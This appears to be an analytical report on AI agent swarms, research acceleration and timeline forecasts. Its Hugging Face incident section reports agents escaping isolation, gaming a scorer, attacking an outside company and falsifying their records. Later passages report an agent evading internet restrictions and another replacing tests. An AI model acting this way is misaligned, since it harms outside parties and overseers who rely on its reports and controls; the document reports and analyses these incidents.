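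By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. At eight hours a day, this is about 25 agent-hours per person, or roughly one agent running around the clock. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The ratio includes time agents spend on dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

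Some of OpenAI's indirect evidence is more persuasive. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. This suggests that agents solve practical problems that used to take up colleagues' time. However, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text agents produced.

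### How much faster the research goes

Agent-hours and lines of code measure activity, which can increase without research advancing much faster. METR tried to estimate how AI use affected progress at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results, which METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

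Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. The two estimates could even both be right. If half of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of

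1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR's estimate is the best outside evidence about progress inside an AI company, but nobody else can properly check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a separate analysis by Anthropic. METR warned that its measure relies on tasks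 that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant, so the doubling is weak evidence that swarms can finish research projects alone. To show that they can, a company would have to publish a list of the projects it gave to agents, including the abandoned ones, with the hours people spent helping and an outside assessment of the results. Even accurate totals of agents, tokens or merged code can't replace this list.

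### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Most directed commercial AI programming tools themselves, so the study shows what happens when AI increases a firm's output, whether or not the agents work as a swarm.

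The company almost exactly met its target. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may have had other causes, such as company-wide changes in how people worked. When He and colleagues compared developers only with others at the company in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more.

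The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. How well a swarm builds a new program may therefore be a poor guide to how well agents would work on a company's old one.

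The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers' coverage, however, rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table combines these shares with the growth in volume.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
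|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, yet about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of repairs within two weeks. These coarse measures would miss code that works now but will be difficult to change in two years. The company had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

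AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same developer in the same month. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, and suggests that the agents' changes may have been smaller and more focused. An organisation could speed up merging by having agents submit small changes, although somebody would still have to check that the changes work together.

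Human review is least common among developers who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. The rate for these developers was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agent fleets were in use, so their other habits explain part of the gap.

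### From written code to used software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI through to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

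| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at almost every stage because people still do much of the later work, such as reviewing the changes, fitting them together, testing the whole product and deciding whether it is ready for customers. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

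Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. In a simplified case with one stage and two equally important inputs, the finished output is

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code the AI supplies and H is the human effort spent on it. If both start at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code would not raise it noticeably further. The firm can go beyond this only by adding human effort or by letting AI do more of the later work, as He and colleagues' company did with review.

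Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications rose from mid-2025, sharply in two of the stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra applications may be of low quality, or people may need longer to find them, but the data cannot distinguish between the two. The data also do not cover software that companies build for their own use, which often has a customer waiting for it.

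Demand sets a similar limit in merger analysis. A buyer that can analyse 50 targets in the time five used to take will probably not buy ten times as many companies, although it may choose better ones. In science, the limit is often how many proposals a laboratory can test, as in the earlier drug example.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence of what a large swarm may do without instructions comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents.

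Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway and worked together to deceive the automatic scorer, which led to the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

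The agents soon developed a division of labour without being given an organisation chart. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message. One that arrived later began to hand out work, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all assignments. The recipients often delegated further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. The agents also adopted signals for owning a task, pausing and vetoing a plan. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

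METR believes that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. This is troubling support for the view that swarms can add capability as well as speed. The incident also shows that a swarm that starts without a planner can produce one while it works. It is unclear from the incident whether OpenAI's multi-agent training contributed.

The case also shows the weakness of checking only results. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce answers that would look correct. They did not rely on it because they expected the scorer to examine how they got their answers. According to METR, OpenAI had not built that check, so the false answers would have been scored as successes on impossible tasks.

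Checking the agents' records as well would have helped, but only if the agents could not alter them. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. A monitor that follows one agent at a time may also miss a plan spread across hundreds of agents. Anthropic says its system for reading records afterwards is meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but its published figures don't show how well this works.

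METR's account has limits. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the communication was missing. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential information, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. The incident also involved unusually persistent agents in a test that rewarded breaking into software, and most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the message board. It therefore does not show how often ordinary swarms would do something similar.

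However, the conditions that started it are common in ordinary projects. A customer may ask for two features that cannot both work, or set a performance target that no program can meet. In SWE-Marathon, a single agent that judged its task infeasible tried to replace the tests. An agent in the same position in a swarm can recruit others. A company can reduce this risk by confirming that a task is possible before assigning it, letting agents report that a task cannot be completed and not treating such reports as ordinary failures, and monitoring messages between agents as well as the finished work.

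## Forecasts of when swarms will complete projects of weeks and months

METR's time horizon gives the simplest forecast of when agents will complete long projects. In March 2026 the longest horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success. If it doubles every d months, it reaches a task of length L hours after

d × log₂(L/16)

months. A 40-hour task is 2.5 times as long as a 16-hour one, which means 1.3 doublings. A 167-hour task, about a month of full-time work, means 3.4. With a doubling every four months, the horizon reaches 40 hours after about 5 months and 167 hours after about 14.

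Many customers need a success rate above 50%. At 80% success, the horizon starts at about 3.1 hours, so the same two tasks are 3.7 and 5.8 doublings away, or about 15 and 23 months. The next table repeats the calculation with two other doubling times measured by METR, 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for the trend since 2019.

| Doubling time | 40 hours at 50% | 167 hours at 50% | 40 hours at 80% | 167 hours at 80% |
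|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | August 2026 | May 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 7 months | December 2026 | March 2028 | May 2028 | July 2029 |

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also suggests a doubling time of about four months. The index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively.

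Two of the dates in the first column have already passed, but no published measurement settles whether agents met them. When METR released a harder set of tasks in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the accompanying post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He converted this figure from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it is itself an extrapolation.

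### What the calculation assumes

- **The starting point is right.** METR's 16 hours is a lower bound. For the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports. With a four-month doubling, the two ends of that interval are more than 14 months apart. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would bring the 80% dates forward by about six weeks.
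- **Every doubling is equally hard.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range, which supports the method for longer tasks, but there is little data beyond 16 hours.
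- **The pace stays the same.** A doubling time measured over two years may not last for another two.
- **Longer tasks are of the same kind.** METR's original tasks were mostly self-contained and easy to score.
- **One agent's horizon applies to a swarm.** A swarm can divide and check its work, but it can also lose work to conflicts.
- **Customers can use the model.** A company may keep its best model to itself for months.

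### Published forecasts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) forecasts that, if the trend holds, AI systems will become capable during 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. This forecast is close to the four-month row of the table and depends on most of the same assumptions. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, covered by the Brazilian magazine Exame, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's earlier *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* was more cautious, saying that agents might match researchers on challenging months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held.

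In the September post that announced its "research intern", OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made a forecast for a more extreme event, an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. He put the chance at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, which it defines as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

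The group had relied on METR's horizon and had described METR's tasks as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By August 2026 it had found serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

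The second method is easy to reproduce. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the gain is u − 1, and the simple version assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling of the gain every five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder stage. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If the speed-up today is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

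All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. However, the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts all assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention or voluntary slowdown.

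METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on one setting. Changing whether the AI Futures model assumes that successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

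In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science published three trajectories for 2030. It calls them planning tools, not predictions, and gives no probabilities.

| Progress by 2030 | Length of project that AI can complete | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Days, in fields where checking is easy | Step in from time to time, handle open-ended work |
| Continues | A month or longer | Set the overall direction |
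| Accelerates | Any length | Formally approve major decisions |

The slow trajectory would be a sharp break from the trend, since METR's 50% horizon was already about two working days in March 2026. The middle trajectory reaches month-long projects by 2030, compared with May 2027 in the simple extrapolation. The dates differ partly because the government's trajectory requires errors to be rare, while the simple extrapolation allows half of all attempts to fail.

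The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. But the institute asked about AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A swarm could complete month-long software projects many years before AI met that standard. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

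### Evidence from real work

AI companies' own records give the best reason to expect later dates. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that take humans two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent with METR's 16-hour horizon should have completed about 82% of the shorter tasks and 71% of the longer ones.

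The next table gives a rough time horizon for each month, estimated by fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates. The fit uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

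Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. If both trends continued, agents would complete half of 40-hour projects by mid-2028 and half of month-long projects by spring 2029, but they would not complete 80% of 40-hour projects until the late 2030s.

The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extrapolate a curve fitted to two points to tasks much shorter than either. But Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes from similar Google data. The capability index would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, by his comparison. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the benchmark's pace. Naam's main point is that performance on real work is improving more slowly than that, so the gap is growing.

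Some of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the work. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the figures understate progress if they gave agents harder tasks as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid unsuitable tasks.

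Reliability also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. If a project needed one of each and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete all three without help about 7% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

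### Judgement, slow feedback and cost

The extrapolation probably works worst for projects that are hard to check. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

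Reinforcement learning works best where checks are quick and clear. A swarm might therefore improve faster at building merger models than at deciding what to pay.

AI agents also show early signs of contributing to research ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that they described developing some of the main ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the programming agent Codex. One said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are evidence of useful collaboration, but much weaker evidence that a swarm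 could choose and finish a research project alone.

Cost may delay use even where the technology works. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at public prices, 62% more than in September. That is about $50,000 in a working month, far more than most employers pay a programmer. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents, since the median respondent to a survey would have given up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep them. But OpenAI does not pay public prices for its own models, and a small firm rewriting an ordinary accounting program would get much less from each agent.

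### Forecasts that have come due

Simon Willison predicted at the start of January 2026 that an AI-assisted web browser would not be realistic until 2029 at the earliest. Later that month, after Cursor's swarm had produced one, he wrote that he "may have been off by three years", as The Decoder reports. The browser displayed pages about as well as he had imagined for 2029. It was still far from ready for everyday use, so his forecast could still prove right for a finished product.

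On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By 5 March, when she was working at METR, she called her software forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more also makes her 24-hour median look low, although METR's estimates may be too uncertain to tell.

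Cotra also thought AI probably would not be able to write a paper from scratch by the end of 2026 that a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. OpenAI's results in September and October appear to have proved this wrong, although journals have not had time to review most of them. She gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost completely automated by the same date. That looks very unlikely, because only weeks are left and people are still central to OpenAI's research.

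For 2025, by contrast, she overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark but underestimated revenue. She predicted combined revenue of about $17 billion a year for three leading companies, and the official resolution was $30.5 billion.

Other forecasters have also made mistakes in both directions:

- **AI 2027.** This 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project described very rapid progress. The group now estimates that reality has moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time by more than 100 times.
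- **The research intern.** Sam Altman said in autumn 2025 that OpenAI would have one by September 2026, and OpenAI declared that it had met the target. As Gear Live (2026) points out, the company set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result itself.
- **Faster AI research.** Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

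In 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated AI on programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check. The scenarios in which AI takes over whole jobs had timelines that were too short.

### What could change the pace

**Computing power and price.** The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, doubling every seven to eight months. A full return to that pace would make the bottom row of the first table more realistic.

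Researchers disagree about how much of the recent acceleration depends on spending. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, while METR attributes most of it, at least at Anthropic, to the use of AI in research. Progress should slow when budget growth does if Imas and Garicano are right, but if METR is right, better models could keep speeding up the research that produces the next ones. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months but, according to Infobae, has little confidence in this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations.

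**Better verifiers.** With a good enough check, a swarm doesn't have to wait for a single agent's horizon to reach 40 hours. Suppose that it divides a 40-hour project into seven pieces of about six hours, and that each attempt at a piece succeeds 35% of the time, as in OpenAI's October data. With a perfect check and up to eight independent tries, each piece succeeds with probability

1 − 0.65⁸ ≈ 97%

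and all seven succeed about 80% of the time. A piece would need fewer than three tries on average. This is roughly what software swarms do when they have a reference implementation, and it helps explain how they already complete projects that look far too long for their models. The earlier cautions about imperfect checks and repeated mistakes still apply.

Proofs are also becoming easier to handle. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If independent mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be an even more striking result than Navier–Stokes. The shorter version would be easier to recheck, although 76,000 lines is still a lot for a person to understand.

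**Trained coordination.** Better training in teamwork could raise the parallel exponent λ, so that large projects finish sooner.

**Pauses in training and release.** OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent evaded its internet restrictions in September, the company announced a wider pause (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). This pause covered running its most capable models with tools, which is what a swarm does. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

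So far these pauses have delayed releases by weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, less than eight weeks after announcing the wider pause. A two-month delay is only half a doubling at the four-month pace. But such delays affect customers more than the forecasts suggest, because the AI Futures Project leaves them out and customers can't use a capability measured inside a company until the company releases it. A serious accident or a new law could cause a much longer delay. Companies also have the most reason to hold back larger swarms with more freedom to act.

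### Dates for the three test cases

For software with good tests, a reasonable range for reaching 50% success on month-long projects is May 2027 (METR's four-month trend) to spring 2029 (OpenAI's data on real work). Swarms may reach that level sooner if they have an excellent way to check their work, and will probably take longer on an old, poorly documented program. Repeating a computational study should follow a similar schedule, since the agents can compare their results with the published ones.

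Mercor's banking test allows a rough estimate for the easier parts of merger analysis. The best agent completed 71% of tasks that take an expert 1.4 hours on average. On METR's typical curve of success rate against task length, this corresponds to a 50% horizon of about four hours in September 2026. Reaching 40 hours would take 3.3 more doublings. That would happen in autumn 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in summer 2028 if it doubles every seven. These dates apply to reading documents and building calculations, not to choosing the assumptions or the price.

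The last column of the table is inferred from this evidence. "None known" means that no forecast for that specific kind of project was found.

| Project | Published forecast | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Software, about 40 hours, good tests | Anthropic: tasks of weeks in 2027 if the trend holds | Swarms already complete some; half of attempts by mid-2028 at the latest |
| Software, about a month, good tests | Government Office for Science: by 2030 if progress continues (a scenario) | Half of attempts between spring 2027 and spring 2029 |
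| Software with changing requirements | None known | Later, with people still deciding what to build |
| Mathematics with a proof checker | None known | Already possible for some open problems, but nobody can say which will be next |
| Repeating a computational study of weeks | None known | Half of attempts between 2027 and 2029 |
| Open-ended AI research lasting months | September 2026 paper: mid-2028, tentatively; OpenAI's target for an automated researcher: March 2028 | Probably after 2029, because judgement is improving more slowly |
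| Laboratory research lasting months | None known | Depends mainly on how long the experiments take |
| Merger analysis: documents and calculations, about 40 hours | None known | Half of attempts between autumn 2027 and summer 2028, with bankers reviewing the work |
| Merger analysis: from target list to recommended price | None known | No date has enough evidence behind it |
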